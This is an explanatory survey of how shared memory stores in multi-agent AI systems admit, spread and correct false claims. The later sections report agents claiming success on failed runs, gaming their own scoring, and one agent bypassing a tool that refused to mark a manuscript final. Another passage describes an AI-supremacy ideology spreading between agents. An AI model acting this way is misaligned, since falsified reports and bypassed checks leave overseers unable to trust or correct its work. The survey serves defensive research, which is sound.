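# Evidence-gated knowledge in multi-agent systems: how verified claims become facts that other agents build on

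## From an agent's claim to a shared fact

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools, checking the results, and reading and writing records. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in teams, and many teams have a shared store, a memory or knowledge base that several agents read and write. An agent can use a sentence that another agent wrote there as a premise without having seen the work behind it.

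Evidence-gated knowledge means checking claims before they enter that store. An agent may propose any claim. A rule or procedure called an admission gate then determines, from the evidence offered, whether the claim goes in. If the claim is admitted, other agents then treat it as a fact. "Fact" here refers to a claim's status in the store, so a fact can be false.

### Why agents share a store

The plainest reason to share results is to avoid repeated work. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studied several agent teams working in parallel on the same long task. Teams that cannot see each other's results run the same web searches, parse the same tables and write the same code. In the study, the teams shared a memory bank, and a small language model was trained to decide after each step whether to store the result. Total running time fell significantly, and task scores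 stayed level or improved. Storing every step did not bring similar gains.

Falsified hypotheses are worth recording too. In *Foundry*, a system for long research projects run by many agents, Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues note that agents without a shared memory waste their budget rediscovering hypotheses that others have already falsified.

Findings also build up from one task to the next. GitHub (2026) described a memory that its Copilot agents share within a code repository. In its example, an agent reviewing a change notices that a version number has to match in three files, and stores that rule with a reference to the line in each file. When another agent later updates the number in one file, it sees the entry and changes the other two. In a trial with developers, 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes were merged with memory and 83% without it.

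None of this makes the stored entries true. The small model in *Learning to Share* learns which results other teams will use, and they may use false ones. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source text has 2012. The wrong year is as relevant, novel and recent as the right one, so a filter that scores entries on those qualities cannot tell them apart.

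### The life of a claim

Suppose a team of coding agents maintains a program. One agent runs the test suite on version 2.3, and no test fails. It proposes the claim "the test suite passes on version 2.3" for the shared store and attaches the log of the run.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) represents such a proposal as w = (a, c, s, t, p), where the five elements are the agent that writes, the content, the scope (who may see it), the time, and the provenance (the record of where the claim came from and what happened to it on the way). In the example, the provenance would name the log, the machine and the exact state of the code. The version number belongs in the content, because without it the sentence could become false the next time anyone edited the program.

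The claim next reaches the gate. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a function that takes the claim, the evidence for it, and what the store already holds, and returns a decision. Its inputs do not include whether the claim is true or who will read it. If the gate admits the claim, every agent on the team can retrieve it from the next round of work onwards.

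A second agent, which is preparing a release, retrieves the fact. It may derive a new claim, "version 2.3 is ready to ship", and propose it with the test result as evidence. Or it may publish the release. Either way, the agent has adopted the fact, which means it has stated the fact or acted on it as true.

Suppose someone then discovers that the test run skipped half of the tests. The team will want a retraction, which withdraws a fact after it has been admitted. To find out what else rested on that fact, the team needs a dependency graph, a record of which facts agents derived from which others. The team can also retract the claim about shipping, but the release itself is harder to take back if customers have installed it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case from customer service in *MemTX*, a protocol for agent memory. An agent records that an order qualifies for a refund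 because a lookup tool returned that answer. If the tool was wrong and the refund has gone out, correcting the record does not bring the money back.

### What a gate can decide, and its two errors

A gate can do one of four things with the claim about the test suite: admit it, ask for more evidence (such as a second run on a clean machine), keep it private in the first agent's notes, or reject it. Keeping it private would suit a result that holds only with that agent's local settings. Li and colleagues' benchmark has nearly the same options, but the last is to abstain, as one of the gates they tested does when it cannot resolve a contradiction. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) uses three outcomes: promote, reject and needs-review, while ConsistencyGate has only two.

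When a gate defers a decision on a claim, it passes the claim to a person or a further check, which takes time. The share of claims passed on this way is the review burden. Qi and colleagues tried a cautious gate on 120 candidate entries, most of them from their own project's agent traces. It sent 83 to review, a burden of 69%.

When a gate does decide, it can make two errors. One is to admit a false claim, which may be an honest mistake or may be poisoning, the deliberate planting of false or harmful content in a store that agents will read. Honest mistakes can closely resemble evidence. Qi and colleagues also had people judge 133 candidate entries from outside coding agents, and the reviewers found none safe to admit automatically, though 11 had passed an automatic verification check. Among the rejected or disputed entries was boilerplate output from pytest, a common testing tool, that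 had been mistaken for proof of a successful test. A gate that checks for the wording of a passing test run can find it even when no relevant test has passed.

The other error is to refuse a true claim. Often this only means that another agent repeats the work, but the harm is greater when the refused claim is a correction. Margalit and colleagues tested a commercial memory service that filtered out near-duplicates before checking for contradictions. "The service runs in region B" is almost the same text as "the service runs in region A", so the filter could discard the correction as a duplicate and leave the old entry in place. The service refused 206 of 400 test writes, though repetitive wording in the researchers' test material caused some of the refusals. In all 90 cases where both conflicting entries were accepted, the service marked the older one as outdated.

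### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The gate's false-admission rate is the share of false claims it admits, and its true-admission rate is the share of true claims it admits. The resulting store error rate is the share of admitted claims that are false.

A gate that admits 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones can produce very different stores, depending on whether it receives 100 claims from a careful team or 100 from a careless one.

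| Claims proposed | True claims admitted | False claims admitted | False-admission rate | Store error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 true, 20 false | 72 | 4 | 20% | 4 of 76, or 5% |
| 20 true, 80 false | 18 | 16 | 20% | 16 of 34, or 47% |

If a share *b* of proposed claims is false, and the gate has false-admission rate *F* and true-admission rate *T*, the store error rate is *bF* / (*bF* + (1 − *b*)*T*). A low store error rate may therefore mean that the gate is good, or only that the agents seldom propose false claims.

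Published papers use nearly the same name for both quantities. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the "false-promotion rate" is the share of unfit candidates that a gate admits, which is a false-admission rate. For Qi and colleagues, "false promotion" is the share of admitted entries that were unfit, which is the store error rate. One of their baselines admitted all 120 candidates and has a false promotion of 0.442. By the benchmark's definition it would score 1, because it admitted every unfit candidate. Zhang and Li's "contamination rate" is also a store error rate.

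Zhang and Li's results show that similar contamination rates can hide a large difference in how many false claims a gate admits. On two sets of real conversations, where half of the proposed claims were false by design, their gate left contamination rates of 34.1% and 36.7%. It admitted 58% of the true claims in the first set and 93% in the second. These figures imply that it admitted about 30% of the false claims in the first set and about 54% in the second. The contamination rates were still close because the gate admitted more true claims in the second set as well.

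An entry that "should not be there" is not necessarily false. Qi and colleagues' reviewers marked an entry as unfit if it was stale, too broad, or of no use outside the task that produced it, so some of the promotions counted as "false" may be true statements.

### True, supported, authorised

Discussions of agent memory often fail to distinguish whether a claim is true, supported or authorised. The claim that version 2.3 passes its test suite is true if the suite passes on that version, supported if the attached log records a pass, and authorised if the agent that made the claim had permission to write to the store. An unauthorised claim may be true, and a claim can be authorised and supported but false if an agent attaches a genuine log from a machine that was set up to skip the failing tests.

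Many gates test whether source text supports a claim. ConsistencyGate prompts a language model several times to rate that support from 0 to 1, and by default admits the claim if the average is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li also score correctness against the source text, so a claim that faithfully repeats a wrong source counts as correct. Li and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a published consistency check, on their benchmark, where false claims could come with source text that supported them. The check rejected at most 1% of false claims with three of the four model families they tried, and 18% with the fourth.

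Other systems control how much authority a memory entry has over an agent. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory that hides the contents of untrusted entries from an agent until a person or an automated verifier endorses them. It proves a limit on how those entries can influence the agent before endorsement, but states that the theorem "does not establish factual correctness". The person or verifier can still endorse something harmful.

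GitHub's memory handles the properties separately. Only activity by contributors with write permission can create an entry in a repository's memory. Each entry cites lines of code, and agents have instructions to check those lines against the current code before they rely on the entry. This division is sensible, but it leaves some claims unproven. In the version-number example, agents can confirm from the cited lines that three files hold the same number today, but they can only infer, reasonably, that the numbers must match.

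### A product launch and the question of wrong facts

In early August 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, an open-source system that gives a team's agents a shared memory hub. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) presents it as a way to spare people from repeatedly explaining a project's background and to carry working methods from one agent to the next. The hub holds four kinds of material. Chat Memory keeps preferences, facts and decisions from conversations. Skills are procedures distilled from completed work. LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages, and Code-Graph indexes a codebase.

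Tencent's Team Memory has fairly detailed access controls. An item can be private (the default), open to the team, restricted to particular users or roles, or assigned to one agent. In *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, Kerner (2026) checked the documentation for what happens when an item turns out to be wrong. He found ownership, versions and status tracking, but no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories.

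Practitioners had raised the same point within hours of the launch. Blake Murphy wrote on X that a wrong fact "now propagates to every teammate's agent instead of just yours". Austin Green asked whose memory wins when two teammates' agents write contradictory facts about the same code.

Skills in Team Memory go through review before a team shares them, and other checks may exist without being documented, particularly in a beta. Still, a status field on a wrong entry does not by itself help an agent that has already used the entry. When GitHub (2026) opened its Copilot memory to all paying customers as a preview, it set entries to expire after 28 days, in addition to being checked before use. Expiry removes true entries along with stale ones, and a false entry can still do a good deal of damage before it expires.

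### Five views on what makes a claim a fact

Designers of these systems disagree about what should qualify a claim for the store. Five views recur, and a working system can combine several of them.

On one view, a claim can be verified only by a check outside the agents' control. In the running example, this means that a separate machine reruns the test suite. Maheswaran and colleagues state the principle as "agents propose, while the host verifies and remembers".

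Another view relies on independent support, meaning evidence from sources that did not copy one another or share a common origin. Qi and colleagues therefore do not count five agents repeating one stale note as five independent sources.

A different approach is to grade every source and agent that a claim has passed through. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts this approach from the methods Muslim scholars use to assess hadith, narrations handed down through named chains of transmitters.

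*PerMIT* represents the view that users and agents should endorse an entry before other agents may rely on it.

MemTX (Li et al.) would accept a claim provisionally and hold back irreversible actions until the claim passes further checks. If the claim proves wrong, MemTX would use the dependency graph to repair whatever agents built on it.

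## How false facts compound when other agents build on them

A store can hold a few false facts without much harm if agents use facts one at a time, but most decisions depend on several. A release may depend on the test result, the list of known bugs, the versions of two libraries and the date of the last security review. If one of these five facts is false, the release can be a mistake.

### Several premises at once

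As before, *b* is the share of proposed claims that are false, and *T* and *F* are the gate's true-admission and false-admission rates. The share of stored facts that are true is one minus the store error rate:

*p* = (1 − *b*)*T* / ((1 − *b*)*T* + *bF*)

If a conclusion rests on *n* facts whose errors are independent, all *n* are true with probability *pⁿ*.

Suppose that 70% of a team's claims are true and that the gate, where there is one, admits 90% of the true ones.

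| False-admission rate | Stored facts that are true | All 5 premises true | All 25 premises true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 91% | 63% | 10% |
| 2% | 99% | 95% | 79% |

The last column shows a second layer of work. Five agents each draw a conclusion from five facts, the store admits all five without rechecking the facts, and a sixth agent builds on those conclusions. If none of the facts overlap, the sixth agent depends on 25 of them, though it has read only five entries.

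When errors are rare, the chance that at least one of *n* premises is false is roughly *n* times the store error rate. For a 90% chance that all five premises are true, a team can tolerate a false-admission rate of about 4.5% in this example. For twenty premises, the limit is about 1.1%.

Refusing true claims also makes the store less reliable. If the gate that admits 20% of false claims admitted only 45% of true ones, the share of stored facts that are true would fall to 84%, and the chance that five premises are all true would fall to 42%. A stricter gate makes the store more reliable only if it reduces the false claims admitted by a larger proportion than the true ones.

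### What the formula leaves out

Errors in different facts often have the same cause. Suppose all five facts came from one test machine, with a 91% chance that all are true and a 9% chance that all are false. That 91% is much higher than the 63% in the table. But if the facts are false, they will still agree with one another, so an agent that compares them will find nothing wrong.

A conclusion can also be true despite a false premise. In the running example, the test run on version 2.3 skipped half of the tests, but if those tests would have passed, the version may well be ready to ship. And an agent can reason badly from true premises. So *pⁿ* is the chance that all the premises are true, not the chance that the conclusion is true. The formula applies only where the conclusion needs every premise. Where any one of several facts would be enough, each extra fact makes the conclusion more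 likely to be true.

### Why checking against the store passes errors on

The sixth agent's problem gets worse if the gate tests new claims only against facts already in the store. Suppose the store holds the false fact that the test suite passes on version 2.3. One agent proposes that the version is ready to ship. This is consistent with the stored fact, so the gate admits it. Another agent reruns the suite properly and proposes that it fails. This contradicts the stored fact, so the gate rejects the correction. The gate's average error rates could still look good, because most claims have nothing to do with that one fact.

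Such a mistake may later look well supported. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which agents store early errors as assumptions that "later reappear as apparent corroboration". Wrong claims can also survive as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory from the previous version, which *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias". This can happen without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), the agent's own past records make up the misleading majority in a store.

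A separate checking agent may not help if it reads the same store. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the central difficulty of verification, and cites an experiment with faulty tools. Agents pointed out the error 91% of the time when a tool openly reported it, but only 59% of the time when the tool returned a wrong value that looked reasonable. A false fact that has passed a gate will usually look plausible. Li and colleagues likewise found, in their benchmark of shared memory, that gates relying on agreement, consistency or source authority each left a way for falsehoods to reach a reader's answer.

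### When a false claim spreads through a team

The formula covers a single conclusion. How many agents end up adopting a false claim depends also on who reads whom. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of epidemics to this question. Each agent *i* has a probability *sᵢ* of having adopted the claim, and from one round to the next that probability changes as follows:

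*sᵢ*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *β aᵢⱼ sⱼ*)]

The transmission rate *β* is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The correction rate *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by checking, correcting itself or forgetting. In the communication graph *A*, *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that none of the agents that *i* reads passes the claim to *i*, so the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one does.

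While very few agents hold the false claim, the number of adopters multiplies each round by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). Here *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the graph, which is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues of its matrix *A*. It measures how fast the number of routes a claim can take multiplies each round. The number of adopters therefore grows early on when *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

In a team of five arranged as a star, a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers who never talk to one another. A claim that starts with the coordinator can reach all four workers in one round, and each can send it back in the next. The number of routes quadruples every two rounds, which averages to doubling each round, so the radius is 2. In a fully connected team of five, everyone reads the other four, so the radius is 4. With a transmission rate of 0.1 and a correction rate of 0.3, the claim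 shrinks by about 10% a round in the star, where the transmission rate times the radius is 0.2, and grows by about 10% a round in the connected team, where that product is 0.4.

The condition is a rough guide. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, the radius is 0, so the condition can never hold. Yet in Xie and colleagues' tests, claims usually traveled the whole length of the chain. The comparison between the star and the connected team also assumes that an agent's influence on each reader stays the same as it gains readers. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) considers senders that divide a fixed amount of exposure among their links. If each agent in the example splits its influence equally among its readers, both teams have a radius of 1 and the star loses its advantage.

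A shared store resembles the fully connected team, since an agent writes an entry once and every agent can read it. It also weakens correction, because a false entry stays readable until someone retracts it, even if the agent that wrote it later reaches a different conclusion.

### Six frameworks, one false notice

Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. They placed an outdated but plausible notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions and tracked which agents relied on it. With five frameworks, every agent did. In a chain built with the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams had a dedicated reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

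In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim reached the whole team when it was given to the coordinator, but when it was given to a worker it reached 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

Instructions carry more authority than ordinary messages, so the first experiment probably overstates how far a casual mistake would spread. A bare false claim inserted as a message corrupted almost none of the final results in most settings, but 47% in one. Framing the claim as company policy or something similar raised the figure to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The wording of a claim can evidently matter as much as the team's structure.

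To fit the model, the researchers also tracked a meaningless codeword through teams of five. The best-fitting correction rates were 0.025 or less, which put both the star and the fully connected team far above the threshold for growth. This is weak evidence about false claims, because agents have no reason to reject a codeword. But fits to the logs of the message attacks also gave correction rates of 0.02 or less, and agents did have reason to reject those messages.

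### Tracing claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of confirmed claims, which records where each confirmed claim came from. A claim that follows from confirmed claims gets a green label, passes through, and becomes confirmed itself. A claim that contradicts them gets a red label, and the message goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. All other claims get a yellow label. Depending on the mode, the system forwards yellow claims with a warning, checks only those from influential agents, or checks them all against outside evidence.

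Averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, this kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs in the mode that used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) and 94% in the strictest mode. Asking agents to review their own messages did so in 32%. The strictest mode used 57,610 tokens for each usable, uncorrupted result, compared with 21,227 for the lowest-token mode.

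Detection alone was not enough. When the researchers kept the screening but removed the power to block messages and send them back, only 3.1% of runs ended uncorrupted, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and token use was nearly five times as high. This makes sense because a false claim that stays in circulation can still serve as a premise. Sending a message back is a modest form of rollback, and it does not repair work that other agents have already built on the claim.

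If a false claim is confirmed, claims that follow from it are labeled green and true claims that contradict it are labeled red. Even the strictest mode sends only yellow claims for outside checking. The small language model that assigned the labels also got one in five of its green labels wrong on a human-annotated test set.

The defence may also have slowed the spread more than it stopped it. In a star-shaped team, the mode that used the fewest resources cut the fitted transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the false claim at the end from 80% to 18%. But the fitted correction rate was zero, so the condition for growth still held. The runs were short, and a slow-growing error would have much more time to spread in a store that agents use for months.

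### Teams that reduce errors

Errors do not always grow as agents pass work along. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 250 chains of three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported material without making the answers more correct.

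Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found mild growth in false claims in a different arrangement, where six agents exchanged answers over five rounds on 1,317 questions. The reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, was 1.08. A false claim sustains itself when this number is above 1. In networks with a few highly connected agents, it was 1.21. A defence that checked claims externally, trusted unreliable agents less and isolated the worst of them reduced the overall number to 0.81.

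Both studies used general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from its training. A model would not have learned in training whether version 2.3 of a private codebase passes its tests, so an agent that reads a false entry about this has less knowledge to correct it with. These results may therefore be too optimistic for many shared stores.

### Adopting a false belief together

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested how often models that know the right answer change it when a group disagrees. They put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models. Each model answered first alone, then after a group of other agents had argued for a particular wrong answer. In another condition, the model received only a summary of the discussion and answered in a fresh session, which is closer to reading a shared store. The table shows the share of originally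 correct answers that became wrong for five of the models.

| Model | Straight after the discussion | From a stored summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 85% |

Most models did better with the summary, but many still gave up a third or more of their correct answers. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more vulnerable than the smallest. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

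The researchers also gave the misleading agents roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually convinced. These roles usually made the agents more persuasive immediately after the discussion. The published figures for role-playing groups with a stored summary are inconsistent. They show GPT-5 losing only 1.67% of its correct answers while its error rate rose from 18% to 39%, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

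Role-playing groups misled the model most when they had six agents. With nine or more, the model made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, well-coordinated group looked suspicious. An agent reading from a store may not get that clue, because it sees the entries without the conversation that produced them.

Instructing GPT-4o to settle on an answer first and justify any change cut the share of correct answers it lost straight after an ordinary discussion from 46% to 18%. Training Llama to resist misleading groups cut its losses to role-playing groups from 99.5% to 18.2%, but it then abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the group was right and agreed with it. Like a gate that rejects everything, an agent that distrusts everything it reads rejects true claims along with false ones. When the training included examples of both good and bad advice,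 the two rates were 21.5% and 1.1%.

### When the majority is right

Groups can also correct a mistaken member. In ordinary debates between agents running the small model Qwen3-8B, *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) found that agents in a wrong minority adopted the correct majority's answer in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the question set. Agents in a correct minority adopted a wrong majority's answer in 23% to 51% of cases. On those figures, discussion helps more than it hurts if most agents start out right.

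In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Becker, Wahle and colleagues report less encouraging results from debates in which some agents had read a false passage and none intended to deceive. They compared these debates with a majority vote among separate answers from the same model, where the same share of answers came from agents that had read the passage. When one agent in three was misinformed, debate was never significantly more accurate than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate. The majority usually outvoted the misinformed agent without convincing it. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

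One likely reason for the difference is that the misinformed agents could still see the false passage, whereas the agents in the Qwen debates had simply made mistakes. A false entry in a store is more like the passage, because an agent may read it again after losing an argument about it.

Debate did help when two or all three agents were misinformed. When it ended in a vote, it beat voting without debate by as much as 24 points. An uninformed agent that disagreed with the misinformed one adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

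Becker and colleagues tried two simple remedies. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting, with no significant loss when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy. As in Xie and colleagues' test without blocking, pointing out a bad claim did little while the claim stayed in the discussion.

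### Ideas that ask to be copied

Some ideas and goals lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write persuasive versions of such ideas, then gave one to a single member of a six-agent coding team. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea by the end. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily.

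A second experiment is more relevant to stores because an idea could survive only in files. Agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped their conversations after each meeting. If an infected agent has probability *p* of converting each agent it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/*p* others. For ideas that came with an action to perform, *p* was about 55% when the text sat in a file that loads automatically at the start of every session, and 17% when it sat in another file. The threshold was therefore about two agents in the first case and about six in the second. Most failures in the second case occurred because the infected agent never brought up the idea. By the same reasoning, a false fact that a system loads into every session should do more harm than one that agents have to look up.

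Many of the ideas changed as agents retold them. For example, a message about dependence on American technology turned into one about the operating system the agents were running on. The versions that stayed intact included an instruction to copy the text word for word. A shared store keeps the exact wording without such an instruction, so retelling does not alter a false fact stored there.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped them almost completely, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. The same search methods also failed to produce an idea that spread through a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the present risk to be real but limited. Their warning would probably be less effective against ordinary errors, because a false claim such as "The test suite passes on version 2.3" contains no request to pass it on and does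 not look like manipulation.

### Recording why a belief changed

In most of these experiments, an agent could see what other agents claimed but not why. The position paper on auditable belief updates proposes recording the reasons. Li and colleagues use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that an agent stores and acts on. Each belief would be stored with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" would reject a large change in a belief if the change had little evidence behind it and exploited the belief's openness to manipulation.

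A further check would give agreement within a group less weight the more the agreeing agents depend on a common source, show signs of coordination, lack evidence or belong to one cluster. This addresses the problem of the five facts from one machine, because the record would show that they share an origin.

The paper's prototype reduced unsafe responses on a set of 1,013 deception cases from 68% to 8%, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memory, it cut the attack success rate from 6.5% to zero. Neither evaluation measured whether the prototype stops honest mistakes from spreading between agents. The paper acknowledges that an extra layer may be brittle and block legitimate changes, and that a record of which beliefs are easy to manipulate could help someone manipulate them. If the evidence field contains only a reference to another stored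 fact, an auditor can trace it back to the original claim but still has to find out whether that claim was true.

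## Admitting only what an outside check confirms

One way to check a claim is to test it before anyone builds on it. The strictest version lets a claim into the shared store only after it passes a test that the proposing agent neither runs nor controls. For version 2.3, the gate would rely on a test run on a separate machine and ignore the log the agent attached.

### Why the proposer should not own the test

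Agents often report success when they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites FrontierChallenge, a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows on which the best agents finished 20. The benchmark's researchers found that when the agent program Claude Code was used with ten different models, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A gate that relied on those messages would have admitted these failed runs, a false-admission rate of about 75%. Newer models may do better.

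Maheswaran and colleagues describe the same problem in searches for better programs and proofs. Agents that score their own work exploit flaws in the scoring and report improvements that fail an independent check.

Agents may also work around a check if they can write to the record it controls. *Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a platform on which agents carry out scientific projects lasting many hours. One agent tried to mark a manuscript as final, but the tool refused because a review had asked for revisions. The agent then saved the manuscript again with a field that declared it final, and noted in the record that the proper tool had "mechanically rejected" the request. The prompt already forbade this. The platform now refuses any save that contains the field.

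Even an honest agent can report gains that disappear on retesting. Suppose it tries 20 changes to a program, none of which helps, and uses a test that a useless change passes by luck 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one change passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent submits one change that passed and the host tests it on fresh data, that change has only a 5% chance of passing again, so a useless change would enter the store in about 3% of such searches.

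The fresh data matter more than the separate machine, because a host that reruns the same code on the same data will reproduce any lucky result.

### Foundry: the host verifies and remembers

Foundry, a system by Maheswaran and colleagues, coordinates swarms, or large groups of agents. Its host, the software that manages the agents, controls both the evaluator and the memory.

A solver agent proposes a result, such as a faster program. The host then runs its own evaluator and uses that score regardless of what the agent reported. The host also keeps a registry of established facts, which combines evidence from independent agents. Two control layers above the solvers, an orchestrator and a hypervisor, assign work within a token budget.

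The shared memory also keeps agents from retesting hypotheses that others have falsified. But a refutation needs as much checking as a success, because an idea may fail only because an agent made a coding error. If the store then records "this idea does not work" as a fact, later agents will avoid the idea, and none of them will produce the result that would correct the entry. Storing what the evaluator measured is safer, for example that one version of a program ran slower on one chip. Wang and colleagues' platform similarly requires each stored dead end to include the conditions under which it applies, the mechanism behind it, the evidence, and what an agent loses by running into it.

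Maheswaran and colleagues applied Foundry to three fields without changing the design for each:

- In mathematics, it improved the upper bound in Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. The problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that no single difference between their members occurs too often.
- In GPU programming, it produced the fastest code on an Nvidia H100 chip for TriMul, a task set by the GPU Mode community.
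- In biology, it matched the best result on an OpenProblems benchmark for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

In all three, a program can score a proposed answer, which is the easiest case for an outside check. Records like these show that the design works in practice, but measuring how much the separation contributes would require a comparison with the same agents grading themselves.

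### Linking a claim to the run behind it

Many scientific claims interpret several results at once, so no single score can confirm them. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent built for such claims. The agent receives a dataset but no question, and may run code up to 40 times to find something worth claiming.

For each pattern it investigates, the agent writes down a main hypothesis, rival explanations, and ways to check for errors in the data or method. It runs code to distinguish between the explanations and stores the output as evidence. A judging step then marks each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. Any unresolved warning sign caps the agent's confidence at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

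In one example, an agent examined a pattern in which dyslexic readers lost more accuracy than others when they read faster. The statistical model supported the pattern, and differences between pages did not explain it. But a robustness test that repeatedly resampled the data was inconclusive, so the agent kept its claim tentative. At the end of each project, a reproduction check confirms that every final claim links to code the agent ran. This shows that the evidence exists, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

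Chen and colleagues compared versions of the agent on 40 tasks. An AI judge gave each claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the evidence supported it and one for how much it added to a first look at the data. A claim counted as high-quality if both scores were at least 4.

| Version | Final claims | High-quality claims | Average support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 381 | 47 (12%) | 4.22 |
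| With sets of rival hypotheses | 277 | 62 (22%) | 3.18 |
| With the judging step as well | 142 | 38 (27%) | 3.63 |
| Full system, which also chooses what to investigate next | 261 | 64 (25%) | 3.76 |
| Full system without its stored records | 184 | 24 (13%) | 3.11 |

The closest rival system produced 52 high-quality claims out of 250, or 21%. Among the versions in the table, the plain agent's claims had the best support, largely because they were less ambitious, and a claim that restates an average is easy to support.

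Adding the judging step as a gate reduced the number of high-quality claims by 39% and the number of other claims by 52%. The comparison is rough because these were separate runs, but it suggests that the step removed only a somewhat larger share of weak claims than of good ones. The stored records seem to have mattered more. Without them, the share of high-quality claims fell by almost half, and support fell too.

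StatefulDiscovery only partly separates the agent that proposes a claim from the test of that claim. The agent cannot choose what its code outputs, but it writes the code and judges the result. The scores also come from an AI judge, although its support scores were within one point of the experts' average on 86% of the claims that experts checked.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record format that would make some of this checking mechanical. Each claim would have its own entry, linked to its evidence and the exact value it relies on. A verifier would add a verdict, such as supported, unsupported or contradicted, and record its own version.

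In one example, a draft reports a score of 87.4 where the experiment log has 84.7. A simple program could follow the link, compare the numbers and mark the claim as failed. A reviewer could then list every unsupported claim in a report without reading through thousands of logged model calls. If a later verifier disagrees, the system keeps both verdicts.

Yin and colleagues propose this but have not tested it against existing logging tools. They acknowledge that it would not prevent fabrication or correct a bad evaluator. Comparing the numbers would catch a copying error, but a claim that accurately reports the score from the wrong experiment would pass.

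### Fixing the test before the result

An agent that can choose its test after seeing the data can usually find one that its claim passes. Wang and colleagues' platform therefore requires agents to state what would count as an answer, and locks that commitment, before any experiment can start. One agent runs the experiment and reports what it measured, and a different agent decides what the result means for the hypothesis. Software then counts how many of the original conditions the evidence meets, without relying on either agent's summary.

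One project tested this on the two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Its exact critical temperature is about 2.269185. The agents committed to the hypothesis that their simulation's estimate would fall within two standard errors of this value under a weighted fit, which gives more precise data points more influence.

| Method | Estimate | Distance from the exact value | Verdict |
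|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted fit, chosen in advance | 2.268776 ± 0.000148 | 2.8 standard errors | Refuted |
| Unweighted fit | 2.269287 ± 0.000087 | 1.2 standard errors | Would have passed |

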